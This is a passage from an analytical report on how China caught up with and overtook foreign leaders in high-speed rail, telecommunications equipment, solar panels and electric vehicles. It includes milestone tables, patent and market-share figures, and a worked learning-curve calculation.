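On 23 July 2011, a CRH2 train ran into the back of a CRH1 near the city of Wenzhou, killing 40 people and injuring nearly 200. Early attention focused on imported parts that Chinese engineers did not fully understand. IEEE Spectrum reported that the ministry had rejected bids from more experienced foreign suppliers and given a Chinese company, Hollysys, the contracts for a backup system that prevents collisions. Hollysys then bought the parts it could not make from Hitachi, which hid how they worked.

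Those parts may have had nothing to do with the crash. The government's inquiry, published that December, mainly blamed serious design flaws in different signalling equipment developed by a Chinese institute, and the ministry's careless approval of it. Lightning had damaged the equipment, which then failed to show that a train was standing on the line. The accident is therefore better evidence about how fast China designed, approved and installed the systems around the licensed trains than about the trains themselves.

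The haste led to delays as well as deaths. Liu had lost his post earlier that year in a corruption investigation, and his successor reduced operating speeds across the network. Investment in railways fell from 744 billion yuan in 2010 to under 600 billion in 2011. Trains did not return to 350 km/h until 2017. China has had no comparable high-speed crash since the one in 2011.

### How long it took

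Measured from the first tender in June 2004, China needed about six years to reach parity and 13 to lead.

| Milestone | Approximate date | Reason for the date |
|---|---|---|
| First copy | 2006 | The Bombardier joint venture delivers licensed trains |
| Home-market majority | 2007–08 | Chinese factories build most of the trains on order |
| Parity | 2010 | The CRH380A enters service, designed for speeds that match or exceed the best foreign trains |
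| Leadership | 2017 | The CR400 runs at 350 km/h, against a maximum of 320 km/h in Japan and France |

Parity could also be dated to 2008, when the Beijing–Tianjin line opened with trains running at 350 km/h, the fastest service in the world, though the trains used Siemens's design. If parity requires an original Chinese train, the date would be around 2016.

China became the market leader earlier, mostly in its domestic market. It had 42,000 km of high-speed line by 2022, 60.8 per cent of the world total, according to Chen and Tang. Xinhua's *China completes design finalization of world's fastest high-speed train* (2026) gives 50,400 km at the end of 2025, about 70 per cent.

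Exports are a weaker part of the record. Chen and Tang say that Chinese high-speed rail equipment has gone to more than 100 countries, but their list of leading customers includes Nigeria, Ecuador and Australia, which have no high-speed lines. The clearest success is Indonesia's Jakarta–Bandung line, which opened in 2023. Indonesia had no high-speed standards of its own, and Xinmin Weekly reports that the line's design, construction and equipment follow Chinese standards.

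### With no faster train to license

Once the CR400 was in service, China could no longer buy a faster wheeled train from anyone. Its next model, the CR450, is expected to carry passengers at 400 km/h. Two prototypes appeared in December 2024. On 5 December 2026, after 70 tests of the complete train and 600,000 km of trial running, the state railway company announced that the design was final.

The main difficulty is air resistance, which rises roughly with the square of speed, so going from 350 to 400 km/h increases it by about 31 per cent. People's Daily's *CR450动车组完成设计定型 全球最快高铁列车迈向量产* (2026) reports that engineers cut the CR450's resistance by 22 per cent and its weight by 10 per cent, so that it uses about as much energy at 400 km/h as the CR400 does at 350. It can make an emergency stop from full speed within 6.5 km. Its top test speed of 453 km/h, which Xinhua calls a record, is lower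 than the CRH380A's in 2010, so the advance is a train economical enough to run at 400 km/h every day.

The CR450 is not yet in service. It still needs a type certificate and a manufacturing licence, and the government's rail technology plan for 2026 to 2030 includes further research on how track, bridges, tunnels, power supply and signalling cope with the train's speed, according to *Accélération du projet de train à très grande vitesse CR450* (2026).

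Chinese engineers have thus kept improving their trains with nobody ahead of them, though not quickly. Top speed is set to rise from 350 km/h in 2008 to a planned 400 km/h, or about 0.7 per cent a year. Speed is a crude measure because it ignores gains in energy use, noise and comfort, and the speed cuts after the Wenzhou crash delayed progress by several years. But the foreign leaders had improved even more slowly. French trains reached 300 km/h in regular service in 1989 and 320 km/h in 2007, a rise of less than 0.4 per cent a year. In the catch-up model, this means China's own-innovation rate only had to exceed a very low rate of progress at the frontier.

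## Telecommunications equipment, from joint ventures to setting standards

China's first digital telephone exchange, installed in Fujian province at the end of 1982, came from Japan. For the next ten years, the country either imported its modern telephone equipment or made it with foreign partners. By 2009 a Chinese company, Huawei, was building one of the world's first two 4G mobile networks. The state bargained for foreign technology in this industry, as it later did with trains, but most of the companies that succeeded were not the ones it had favoured.

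### Imported exchanges and Shanghai Bell

A digital exchange connects telephone lines to one another under the control of a computer program, and handles speech as numbers. The Chinese and Belgian governments established Shanghai Bell, the first joint venture to make digital exchanges in China, in 1984 after long negotiations. According to *Path-following or Leapfrogging in Catching-up* (Liu and Dalum, 2008), the company began producing a Belgian design in 1986, with Chinese partners holding 60 per cent of the shares.

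Mu and Lee (2005), in *Knowledge diffusion, market segmentation and technological catch-up*, called the policy behind the joint ventures "trading market for technology". Its direct results were doubtful. Foreign partners usually dominated the ventures' boards and kept the most important technology to themselves, while the Chinese partners, mostly state companies, had little incentive to master it.

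Knowledge still spread through people. Shanghai Bell opened maintenance centres across the country and taught many engineers how its exchange worked. Chinese engineers also did about 80 per cent of the work of adapting the exchange to individual customers, which required them to learn its software.

The first successful Chinese design came out of this experience. A ministry institute had developed a digital exchange in 1986 but failed to commercialise it. In 1989 a state company that was a partner in Shanghai Bell hired an engineering institute of the People's Liberation Army to try again. The chief engineer had worked for years with the Japanese exchange, and the team combined features of the Japanese and Belgian machines with newer ideas from computer design. They finished the HJD-04 in November 1991, and it went on sale the next year at half the usual price per line.

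### Villages before cities

Foreign companies designed their telephone exchanges for large cities and charged prices that small towns could not pay. The HJD-04 was a smaller system for counties, towns and villages. Great Dragon, the state-backed company that sold it, had 14 per cent of the Chinese market by 1998, but two other Chinese companies, Huawei and ZTE, soon overtook it.

Ren Zhengfei, a former army officer, founded Huawei in 1987 to sell telephone exchanges imported from Hong Kong. According to Lee, Huawei produced its own small analogue exchange in 1991 by taking foreign equipment apart. ZTE released a digital exchange for rural areas in 1993. Liu and Dalum date Huawei's digital exchange, the C&C08, to 1995, though Huawei's own histories put the first version in 1993. Both companies also made equipment that let different makes of exchange work together. The need for this was peculiar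 to China, which had bought all the main foreign models.

Chinese companies' share of the home market for exchanges rose from about 10 per cent in 1992 to 43 per cent in 2000. Great Dragon did not invest enough in new products to keep up, whereas Huawei spent 10 to 15 per cent of its sales on research. Huawei and ZTE also hired engineers whom the joint ventures had trained. A former technology chief at one of Nokia's Chinese partners told Liu and Dalum that many of its staff had left for Huawei and ZTE.

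### What a mobile standard is

A mobile standard is the set of technical rules that lets a mobile phone work with radio masts and exchanges made by other companies. It specifies, for example, how phones share radio frequencies, how they encode a signal and how the network passes a call from one mast to the next. Engineers from competing companies negotiate these rules in international bodies, and about once a decade they agree on a new generation. The first generation (1G) carried analogue speech, 2G was digital, 3G brought usable mobile internet, and 4G and 5G made it much faster.

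A standard-essential patent covers an invention that anyone following the standard must use. Its owner can therefore charge every manufacturer, but has normally promised to do so on fair and non-discriminatory terms.

A published standard helps followers because it specifies exactly what the next product must do, but standards can also keep followers out. China adopted GSM, the European 2G standard, in 1994. Huawei installed its first GSM system in Inner Mongolia in 1998, but foreign manufacturers had learned from losing the village market and cut their prices this time. *The long march to catch-up* (Li, Capone and Malerba, 2019) reports that Huawei and ZTE together still had only 13 per cent of China's GSM equipment market in 2007, against 42 per cent for Ericsson of Sweden. The two Chinese companies looked for customers abroad instead, beginning in Russia, Latin America, Africa and other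 places that Western companies had neglected.

### China's own 3G standard

For 3G, the government wanted a standard that Chinese companies owned. In 1994, two Chinese engineers working in the United States began developing what became TD-SCDMA. It sent and received on a single frequency band by switching rapidly between the two, while the European and American 3G standards used a separate band for each.

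The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, accepted TD-SCDMA in May 2000, when it existed mainly as a computer simulation. Turning it into working equipment took most of a decade. Siemens did much of the development and at one stage held 22 per cent of the patents on the standard's time-division method, so even the national standard depended on a foreign partner. The government held back rival standards until TD-SCDMA was ready, and China issued its first 3G licences only in January 2009, more than seven years after Japan opened a commercial 3G network.

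TD-SCDMA did poorly. China Mobile, the country's largest operator, had to use it while its two competitors used the foreign standards. At the end of 2012 China Mobile had nearly two-thirds of China's mobile subscribers but under 40 per cent of those on 3G. Operators in other countries showed almost no interest in TD-SCDMA. Shan and Jolly (2011) and Liu and Dalum both concluded that leapfrogging had caused Chinese companies more trouble than following the established path.

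But the long delay had a useful side effect. With no 3G market at home, Huawei had to sell equipment for the European standard abroad. In December 2004 it won its first such contract in Europe, from the Dutch operator Telfort. When China finally opened its 3G market in 2009, Huawei and ZTE took 53 per cent of equipment sales in the first year. TD-SCDMA had some lasting value too, because it gave Chinese engineers experience with sending and receiving on one band, which 4G and 5G can also do.

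### A shrinking lag

With each new technology, Chinese companies took less time to produce working equipment:

| Technology | First commercial use anywhere | First use of Chinese equipment | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital exchange | 1970 | 1992 | 22 years |
| 2G (GSM) | 1992 | 1998 | 6 years |
| 3G (European standard) | 2001 | 2004 | About 3 years |
| 4G (LTE) | 2009 | 2009 | None |

A Nordic operator opened the first 4G networks in Stockholm and Oslo in December 2009. Ericsson built the Stockholm network, and Huawei built the one in Oslo.

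Li and colleagues attribute this progress to two features of the industry. Chinese companies could survive in poor and rural markets while their products were still inferior, and each new generation of technology gave them another chance in richer markets. To test this explanation, they built a computer simulation that reproduced the history, then changed its conditions. The simulated Chinese companies failed to catch up if the rural market was too small or if each generation made earlier skills useless. The simulation cannot prove the explanation, because its designers adjusted it to fit the real outcome. But it does suggest that a new technology helps latecomers catch up only if they have skills from the previous one.

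### Huawei and Ericsson

Lee compares the two companies' patents and finds that Huawei caught up with Ericsson in technology several years before passing it in revenue in 2012. Huawei filed more patents than Ericsson from 2007, and by 2008 it cited its own earlier patents as often as Ericsson cited its own. Huawei's patents also drew on more recent technology and cited more scientific papers than Ericsson's. Lee concludes that Huawei started by imitating but overtook Ericsson by developing different technology.

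Lee measures the quality of patents by how many later patents cite them. By this measure, Huawei's patents were better than Ericsson's from the beginning, in the 1990s, when Huawei was still selling cheap telephone exchanges to villages. This result looks too favorable to Huawei, which had few patents then and may have filed only its best inventions.

Huawei's technology was only partly different from its foreign rivals'. It sold equipment for the same standards as Ericsson, and *从追赶到领先* (Xu 2019), an account of Huawei's research by one of its directors, recommends following mainstream world standards. The truly different technology, TD-SCDMA, did badly. Within the mainstream standards, Huawei did build things differently. According to Xu, in 2005 it introduced the first base station (the radio equipment at a mast) that came in separate parts, which made it easier to install, and two years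 later one that handled 2G and 3G together. European manufacturers then brought out similar products. This is Huawei's own account, but if it is right, foreign companies were copying Huawei several years before it passed Ericsson in sales.

### Why patent counts mislead

Huawei claimed about 2 per cent of the essential patents for GSM, 6 per cent for the European 3G standard and 15 per cent for 4G, according to Li and colleagues. For 5G, the patent analysts IPlytics ranked Huawei first in early 2021, with about 15 per cent of the declared patent families (groups of patents on the same invention). ZTE had about 10 per cent and Ericsson less than 5 per cent.

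These figures count the patents that companies themselves declare essential, and the standards bodies do not check those claims. In 2005, the engineers David Goodman and Robert Myers examined the patents declared for 3G and judged only about a fifth to be essential. Companies have good reason to declare too many, because a large portfolio helps them negotiate licensing fees. A count also gives a minor refinement the same weight as an idea on which the whole system depends.

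Licence fees give a different ranking. Huawei reported 560 million dollars of licensing revenue for 2022, while Ericsson earned about a billion and the American company Qualcomm more than six billion. Fees are also a biased measure, because they cover older generations too and Huawei started charging late. But they make it hard to believe Huawei's patents were worth three times as much as Ericsson's.

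### Copied code and state credit

Huawei's critics attribute its rise partly to copying. In January 2003 the American company Cisco sued it for copying the software of its routers, the machines that direct internet traffic. Huawei admitted that its product contained some Cisco code, which it removed, and Cisco dropped the case in 2004 after Huawei agreed to further changes. In 2020 American prosecutors charged Huawei with conspiring to steal trade secrets from six companies, which it denied. Copying probably saved Huawei time in routers, but it can hardly explain how Huawei opened a 4G network in the same month as Ericsson, when there was no finished network to copy. Lee suggests that disputes with companies like Cisco pushed Huawei towards scientific research, which nobody owns.

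State credit mattered more for sales. The state-owned China Development Bank offered Huawei and its customers $10 billion of credit in 2004 and $30 billion in 2009, so a phone company in a poor country could borrow Chinese money to buy Chinese equipment. In 2019 the Wall Street Journal estimated Huawei's total state support, including loans and tax breaks, at up to $75 billion. Huawei disputed this estimate. Western suppliers also use export credit, though on a smaller scale. Cheap loans help explain Huawei's market leadership but explain less of its technical leadership, although larger sales did pay for more research.

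### Into "no man's land"

In May 2016 Ren told an interviewer that Huawei's goal was "to blaze a trail into No Man's Land in the telecom industry", according to China Daily's *Huawei boss shares his recipe for success* (2016). He sounded much less cheerful at a national science conference in Beijing later that month. He said Huawei had lost its way and was entering a no man's land with no guide, no established rules and no followers. He also said the speed it had gained by following others would gradually fall.

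Ren gave a technical reason as well. Communications engineering was approaching a limit that the American mathematician Claude Shannon had proved in 1948. The greatest rate C at which a radio channel can carry information without error is

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

where B is the width of the frequency band, S the strength of the signal and N the strength of the noise. Better coding can bring a system closer to C but never past it, and doubling the signal strength adds less than one bit per second for each hertz of bandwidth. Xu writes that 5G coding almost reaches the limit. Further gains have to come mainly from wider bands and more antennas.

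Huawei responded by spending more on research. Its research budget rose from 8.6 billion yuan in 2007 to 76.4 billion in 2016, according to lecture slides from Cambridge Judge Business School. It passed 100 billion in 2018 and reached about 180 billion in 2024, a fifth of revenue. Much of this went on phones, chips and computing, so these totals overstate its spending on network research. According to Xu, two to three billion dollars a year went to basic and exploratory research, as Huawei tried to move from engineering for known customers to inventing new technology.

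Huawei's best-documented contribution to setting standards is its work on polar codes, a method of correcting transmission errors that the Turkish professor Erdal Arıkan published in 2009. Huawei spent years making the method practical, and in November 2016 the standards body 3GPP chose it for the control signals of 5G. For the data itself, 3GPP chose a rival method that Qualcomm and others supported, based on American research from the 1960s. Huawei had thus helped to set the frontier, but it did so in a committee with its competitors and by building on published research, which a company can still use when it has no leading firm left to follow.

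By 2018 some customers thought Huawei was ahead. Neil McRae, chief architect of the British operator BT, called it the only true 5G supplier at the time, though he was speaking at a Huawei event. But in 2019 the British government's oversight board for Huawei reported serious defects in how the company wrote and maintained its software.

Huawei's own-innovation rate, λ in the catch-up model, was therefore at least close to the pace of the frontier. The frontier moved much faster in telecommunications than in trains. Peak data rates rose from about 2 megabits per second in early 3G to 300 in 4G, although part of the increase came from operators using wider frequency bands.

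### Under American restrictions

In May 2019 the United States barred American companies from selling to Huawei without a licence, and in 2020 it extended the rules to foreign-made chips produced with American technology. Huawei's revenue fell by 29 per cent in 2021. Sales of phones and other consumer products fell by half, partly because Huawei had sold off its cheaper phone brand, but sales to network operators fell by only 7 per cent.

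Networks need far fewer advanced chips than phones do, and Huawei had stockpiled parts. It also had a protected home market, where operators built more 5G base stations than the rest of the world combined. Several Western countries, including Britain and Sweden, excluded Huawei from their 5G networks. Yet the research firm Dell'Oro put Huawei's share of the world telecommunications equipment market at about 30 per cent in 2023, twice Nokia's. ZTE had another 11 per cent.

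Huawei's recovery was difficult. Ren said in 2024 that the company was "still struggling" (Lim, 2024) and in 2025 that its chips remained a generation behind American ones (Fortune, 2025). Huawei still had access to foreign ideas under the restrictions. In *Ren Zhengfei's Interview with South China Morning Post*, published by Huawei, Ren said that the company still had to learn from the United States and that anyone could read American research papers online. The episode is therefore much better evidence of how Huawei would manage without certain foreign parts than of how it would manage without foreign research.

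### How long it took

| Milestone | Approximate date | Reason for the date |
|---|---|---|
| First copy | 1986 | Shanghai Bell makes a Belgian digital exchange |
| Home-market majority | 2009 | Huawei and ZTE supply 53 per cent of China's new 3G equipment |
| Parity | 2009 | Huawei opens a 4G network at the same time as Ericsson |
| Leadership | 2017–18 | Huawei leads in mobile network sales and is among the first with 5G equipment |

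China took about 25 years from its first joint venture to reach parity and 33 to lead. Measured from Huawei's own first exchange in 1991, the figures are 18 and 26 years. Chinese companies probably reached a majority share in fixed-line exchanges soon after 2000, several years before they did in mobile equipment.

The date when Huawei took the lead is the most debatable. *华为的变与不变* (Hu 2019), a study of the company by a Tsinghua University professor, starts its overtaking phase in 2005. The 2012 revenue comparison would also give an earlier date, but Huawei's revenue by then included phones, a business Ericsson had left. In mobile network equipment alone, the research firm IHS Markit put Huawei ahead in 2017, with 28 per cent of the market to Ericsson's 27. Technical leadership is harder to date because Ericsson and Nokia have stayed so close.

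### Work on 6G

6G will show more clearly what Huawei can do as a technological leader. China set up a national 6G research group in 2019, before most people had used 5G. *Scientific Hypotheses and Huawei's Business Vision for the Future* (Zhou, 2022), by the head of Huawei's strategic research institute, presents ten problems that the company thought the industry would have to solve, the kind of agenda that Huawei used to take from others.

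The International Telecommunication Union agreed on the general aims of 6G in November 2023, and 3GPP began its technical studies in 2025. Engineers expect the first full specification near the end of the decade and commercial networks from about 2030. Huawei and ZTE are negotiating the specification with Ericsson, Nokia, Qualcomm and Samsung, so each company will see most of its rivals' proposals years before anyone has a product to sell.

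## Solar panels and leadership through manufacturing scale

China became the world's largest producer of solar panels in 2008, six years after Suntech, the company that did most to start the Chinese industry, opened its first production line. Manufacturers got the technology by buying ready-made production lines from foreign machine builders, without a ministry bargaining for it as one did for trains. They sold nearly all their panels abroad.

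### From quartz to panel

Crystalline silicon accounts for about 98 per cent of solar panels, according to ITRPV (2026), an annual industry roadmap. Turning it into a panel takes four steps:

1. A chemical plant purifies silicon from quartz until it is more than 99.999 per cent pure. The product is polysilicon.
2. A furnace melts the polysilicon and forms it into a solid block, or ingot, which saws slice into thin wafers.
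3. A factory turns each wafer into a cell by treating its surfaces so that sunlight drives an electric current, then adding metal contacts.
4. An assembly plant solders cells together and seals them behind glass to make a module, the finished panel.

De la Tour, Glachant and Ménière interviewed ten Chinese solar companies for *Innovation and international technology transfer* (2010) and counted the firms that sold complete, or "turnkey", production lines. A buyer with little technical knowledge could start one of these lines.

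| Step | Chinese share of world output, 2007 | Sellers of turnkey lines, 2009 | Share of the industry's profit, 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polysilicon | 2.5% | Not counted | 41% |
| Ingots and wafers | Under 5% | 1 for ingots, 9 for wafers | 41% |
| Cells | 27% | 15 | 11% |
| Modules | 27% | 26 | 7% |

Chinese firms were strong where they could buy the whole factory, and those steps earned the least. Cheap labour also helped in module assembly.

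Polysilicon production was much harder to enter. The basic chemistry had been public for decades, but American, German and Japanese producers kept their low-cost methods of controlling the reactions secret. The Chinese government paid research institutes to work out these methods, and by 2006–07 China had 37 per cent of the world's new polysilicon patents, though it still made very little polysilicon.

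### Knowledge, machines and customers from abroad

Suntech's founder, Shi Zhengrong, earned a doctorate in solar cells at the University of New South Wales in Australia under Martin Green, one of the field's leading researchers. Shi then helped run research at Pacific Solar, a company that grew out of the university, and recruited several of Suntech's co-founders there, as Green recounts in pv magazine's *Revisiting the history books*. Suntech opened its first line in 2002, using largely second-hand equipment. Each year the line could make enough cells to generate 10 megawatts (MW) in full sun. A week later the German company SolarWorld opened a 30 MW line that it had bought ready to run for 40 million euros.

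Other Chinese firms also relied on people with foreign training. De la Tour and colleagues found that 61 per cent of board members at the three largest firms had studied or worked abroad. *Intellectual Returnees as Drivers of Indigenous Innovation* (Luo, Lovely and Popp, 2013) linked foreign experience among a company's leaders to more patents.

The machines came mainly from Europe and the United States, and their makers usually trained the buyer's engineers. The makers also learned from each customer how to improve the process and could pass those improvements on to the next. Licensing, which was very important in high-speed rail, played almost no part, and De la Tour and colleagues knew of only one case, in 2008. A Chinese firm could enter the industry without a competitor's permission because machine builders were willing to supply it.

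Foreign subsidies created the demand for Chinese panels. Germany began guaranteeing a generous price for solar electricity in 2000, and Spain had a similar scheme from 2006. China exported about 98 per cent of its panels in 2008 and accounted for only about 2 per cent of world demand in 2009. Much of the capital was also foreign. Suntech listed in New York in 2005, and Chinese solar companies eventually raised more than seven billion dollars on American stock exchanges, according to ACAP (2016), an Australian research centre.

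China's central government was slow to notice the solar industry. Green points out that at the end of 2007 it was still planning for only 1.8 gigawatts (GW) of solar power in China by 2020. The country ended up with about 250 GW. Local governments had helped earlier, including in Wuxi, where Suntech began, but large national support came only after 2008, by which time Chinese firms already led the world in cells and modules.

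### From a third of the market to four-fifths

China's share of cell and module production rose from 1.6 per cent in 2003 to 35 per cent in 2008. *Innovation and technology transfer through global value chains* (Zhang and Gallagher, 2016) describes firms that started with modules and then expanded into other steps of the chain, the usual order for latecomers.

By 2022 China had more than 80 per cent of world manufacturing capacity at every stage of solar panel production, according to the International Energy Agency's *China currently dominates global solar PV supply chains*. It was also home to the ten largest suppliers of solar manufacturing equipment. In 2009 almost no Chinese company could supply a complete production line, so within 13 years China had replaced the foreign equipment makers it had started with.

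The International Energy Agency's (IEA) *Recent trends* puts China's share in 2024 at 80 per cent of modules and 90 per cent of wafers and polysilicon. *Trends in Photovoltaic Applications* (2025), from the agency's research programme IEA PVPS, gives a higher figure of 86 per cent for modules. *China's clean tech manufacturing dominance a supply chain risk* (2026), in pv magazine Australia, reports that one wafer factory in Inner Mongolia could meet the solar demand of the European Union and India.

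Lower costs explain much of this concentration. In 2022 the IEA estimated that making panels in China cost 10 per cent less than in India, 20 per cent less than in the United States and 35 per cent less than in Europe. Cheap electricity matters most for polysilicon, because electricity makes up over 40 per cent of its cost.

### The learning curve

In many industries a product becomes cheaper as manufacturers gain experience. A technology follows a learning curve if its cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each time the total quantity ever produced doubles. This percentage is the learning rate. If P₀ is the price when cumulative output is X₀, the price at a later output X is

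P = P₀ (X/X₀)^(−b)

and the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−b).

Gapminder's *Solar panel price trend* (2023) provides figures for an example. From 1976 to 2000, the world's cumulative solar capacity grew from 1.08 to 1,103 MW, almost exactly ten doublings. The price of a module fell from $86.73 to $5.66 per watt, in 2021 dollars. Each doubling therefore multiplied the price by

(5.66/86.73)^(1/10) = 0.76

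which is a learning rate of 24 per cent.

Chinese companies played almost no part in those first ten doublings. Capacity then doubled nearly ten more times by 2022, to about 1.05 million MW, mostly with Chinese panels. The price fell to 26 cents, a learning rate of 27 per cent. At the old learning rate, it would have fallen only to about 38 cents.

Chinese manufacturers did somewhat better than the old trend, but most of the price fall was in line with that trend, given how much they produced. Their larger contribution was probably producing so many panels. The first doubling after 1976 took about one extra megawatt of panels, while the last before 2022 took about half a million megawatts.

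A learning curve doesn't prove that experience lowers costs, since low prices also increase sales. Our World in Data's *Learning curves* cites a study of weapons production in the Second World War, when demand rose for reasons unrelated to price, and costs still fell faster as output grew. Estimates of solar's learning rate vary. Our World in Data uses 20 per cent, an average from older studies, while ITRPV calculates 26 per cent for 1976 to 2025. Recent estimates may be too high, because they use prices rather than costs, and many manufacturers have been selling at a loss.

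### Fourteen years from output to records

A solar cell's efficiency is the share of the sunlight's energy that it turns into electricity. Green's group set a world record for silicon cells in 1983, at 18 per cent. It held the record for the next 31 years, according to UNSW's *The research powering the global solar revolution* (2024), and eventually reached 25 per cent. Japanese companies then took the lead, and Kaneka reached about 26.7 per cent in 2017.

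In November 2022, LONGi became the first Chinese company to hold the efficiency record for silicon solar cells, at 26.81 per cent (pv magazine, *Longi claims world's highest efficiency for silicon solar cells*, 2022). China had by then been the largest producer for 14 years. LONGi beat a five-year-old record by only about a tenth of a percentage point, so the foreign leaders had almost stopped improving.

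LONGi has since moved faster. Its silicon cells reached 28.13 per cent efficiency in April 2026, according to China Daily, close to the theoretical limit of about 29.4 per cent for silicon alone. LONGi also leads in tandem cells, which add a layer of perovskite to the silicon to capture more of the light. Its tandem record is 35.5 per cent, according to PV Tech's *LONGi reports 35.5% efficiency for silicon-perovskite tandem solar cell*.

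Competition from China may have helped slow its rivals. Panasonic, another former record holder, announced in 2021 that it would stop making solar cells. But Andres (2022), in *Was the Trade War Justified?*, studied 4,632 European firms from 1999 to 2018 and found that those facing more competition from Chinese imports innovated more.

### Invented abroad, perfected in China

Almost all the basic technology in Chinese solar panels came from other countries. Bell Labs in the United States made the first practical silicon cell in 1954. The Siemens process, developed in Germany in the 1950s, still produces about 85 per cent of polysilicon, according to PV Tech's *ITRPV 2026* (2026).

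The main cell designs are foreign too. Green's group developed PERC, which adds a layer to the back of the cell to reduce energy losses. UNSW's *How a 50% efficiency leap unlocked a $1tn industry* reports that PERC made up about 90 per cent of world output in 2022. TOPCon, which uses a very thin oxide layer under the contacts, has since replaced it as the leading design. UNSW says its researchers pioneered this as well, though the Fraunhofer institute in Germany developed the modern version.

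Chinese firms spent little on research when they took over the market. In de la Tour and colleagues' comparison, four Chinese firms spent 0.4 to 0.8 per cent of revenue on it in 2008, while four foreign competitors spent 1.4 to 5 per cent. The Chinese firms filed many patents but extended only 1 per cent of them abroad, partly because officials considered patent counts when awarding subsidies.

However, patents don't cover much of what these companies did. The interviewees said that most innovation happened on the production line and that firms kept it secret. Making a laboratory cell by the billion in a factory takes a great deal of engineering. The efficiency of typical commercial panels rose from about 17 per cent to almost 25 per cent in ten years (Philipps and Warmuth, 2026, *Photovoltaics Report*), while China was making most of them. Chinese manufacturers did most of the work of making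 panels cheap, though foreign researchers had invented nearly all the designs.

### Bankruptcies, tariffs and overcapacity

The boom after 2008 produced far more factories than the world needed. Module prices fell by more than half between 2010 and 2012. Solyndra in the United States failed in 2011 and Q-Cells in Germany in 2012. Suntech had started the Chinese industry and had an early lead, but its main Chinese subsidiary went bankrupt in 2013 after the parent company failed to repay its bondholders. The industry kept growing after the bankruptcy.

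The United States imposed duties on Chinese panels in 2012, and the European Union followed. By 2022 governments had 16 duties and import taxes on solar products in place, up from one in 2011, according to the IEA. Some Chinese companies moved production to South East Asia, and the United States then extended duties to several countries there. These measures covered only 15 per cent of demand outside China in 2022, so they did little to weaken China's overall position.

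A second, larger glut followed. At the end of 2025 the world's factories could make about 1,460 GW of modules a year, but shipments that year were 706 GW. The ten largest manufacturers lost $4.5 billion in 2024, according to the IEA. *Trends of PV industry* (Kaizuka and Okazaki, 2026) lists company forecasts for 2025 in which the five worst-hit Chinese firms, including LONGi, expected to lose a combined 32 to 36 billion yuan, or roughly $5 billion. PV Tech's *Top Chinese PV players' combined deficit tops RMB10 billion in H1 2026* reports that losses continued at every step of the supply chain in 2026.

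Chinese officials call this kind of competition "involution", meaning that everyone works harder and nobody gains. Their campaign against it has had limited success. In late 2025 nine polysilicon producers and the industry association set up a joint company, which observers expected to hold surplus stock. In January 2026 the competition regulator warned that the company might break antitrust law, and prices started falling again. In April the government ended a 9 per cent tax refund on exports. In August eight polysilicon producers pledged not to sell below cost (Zhang, 2026, *Eight major polysilicon producers in China pledge to avoid below-cost sales*). New standards on energy use and cost accounting, meant to force weaker firms out, followed in September (Caixin Global, 2026, *China Moves to Rein In Solar Price War as Oversupply Batters Industry*).

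### How long it took

| Milestone | Approximate date | Reason for the date |
|---|---|---|
| First copy | 2002 | Suntech opens its first line |
| Market leadership | 2008 | China makes 35 per cent of the world's cells and modules |
| Home-market majority | By about 2010 | China starts installing panels in quantity, nearly all of them Chinese |
| Parity and technical leadership | 2022 | LONGi takes the silicon cell record |

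China took six years to become the largest producer and 20 to gain the efficiency record. Counting from the 1980s, when a few state factories bought small foreign production lines, would add more than 15 years to both figures. Measuring by ordinary panels would put parity much earlier, since Chinese panels were selling widely in Germany by 2008, but the best foreign cells stayed ahead until 2022.

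For most of this period, China led in solar manufacturing but was still behind in cell design. Module prices fell by about 16 per cent a year from 2010 to 2022, when Chinese firms had no cheaper foreign factories to imitate. Some of the fall came from shrinking profits, but it is still good evidence that these firms were innovating quickly in manufacturing on their own. They kept using cell designs from foreign laboratories, and might have improved more slowly without them.

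Tandem cells may show whether this is changing. Researchers in Japan made the first perovskite solar cell in 2009, and the British company Oxford PV sold the first commercial tandem panels in 2024. The ITRPV industry roadmap projects that mass production of tandem cells will begin around 2027.

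## Electric vehicles and entry at a change of technology

Chinese solar companies entered a young industry with few large rivals. Chinese carmakers faced companies with a century of experience, and after some twenty years of joint ventures they still could not match foreign engines. Yet by 2025 Chinese companies made 60 per cent of the electric cars sold worldwide, according to pv magazine Australia, and Volkswagen and Toyota were developing cars with Chinese partners. (Sales figures for electric cars usually include plug-in hybrids, which have a petrol engine as well as a battery that drivers can charge from the mains.)

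### What batteries did to carmakers' knowledge

*China's leapfrogging in electromobility* (Altenburg, Corrocher and Malerba, 2022) explains why the change from engines to batteries hurt established carmakers. Their main skill was making engines and gearboxes, and a battery car needs no engine, exhaust system or fuel tank. It also has far fewer moving parts, which makes it easier for a new company to build. Its most valuable and complicated component is the battery.

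China already made lithium batteries for phones and laptops. BYD began as a phone battery company in 1995 and bought a small state-owned carmaker in 2003. CATL, now the world's largest battery manufacturer, grew out of a company that supplied batteries for consumer electronics.

This was a window of opportunity in Lee's sense, and government policy helped open it. Altenburg and colleagues point out that earlier changes of technology, such as the computer, mostly began with inventions and spread through markets. The move to cleaner technology depends much more on regulation and subsidy, so a government can choose to make the change early at home.

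Chinese companies still started slightly behind. Panasonic of Japan and the Korean companies Samsung and LG Chem led in car batteries, and Tesla led in electric cars from its first model in 2008. But these leads were only a few years old and far easier to close than the lead in engines.

### Does the window explain the rise?

If new technology devalued old skills, it should have hurt China's own engine specialists too. Trucks are a good test, because all the manufacturers had the same government and customers. According to the IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026), China's five largest makers of conventional trucks have nearly 90 per cent of the country's truck market, but they made less than half of the electric trucks sold there in 2025. Newcomers with no engine-powered models made almost 30 per cent of them.

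Other facts fit less well. Brazil, India and South Africa had the same window, and none of them has produced a carmaker like BYD. A window seems to help only a country that already has relevant skills and a large market. Chinese companies have also become much better at selling conventional cars. Electric models made up a little over 35 per cent of China's car exports in 2025, and the rest, roughly 4.5 million cars, were conventional. Many of the recent buyers were in Russia, which most foreign carmakers had left, but exports on that scale suggest that Chinese carmakers would have risen without electric cars, though more slowly.

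The established companies have not collapsed either. Whitfield and Wuttke (2024) found that eight of the ten largest carmakers by revenue in 2023 still had their headquarters in North America, Western Europe or Japan.

### From research programme to mass market

The Ministry of Science and Technology started a national programme on electric vehicles in 2001, with a budget of about 880 million yuan over five years. It covered hybrids, battery cars and hydrogen fuel cells, since nobody knew which would succeed. Wan Gang, an engineer who had worked for Audi in Germany, had proposed the programme. He became science minister in 2007.

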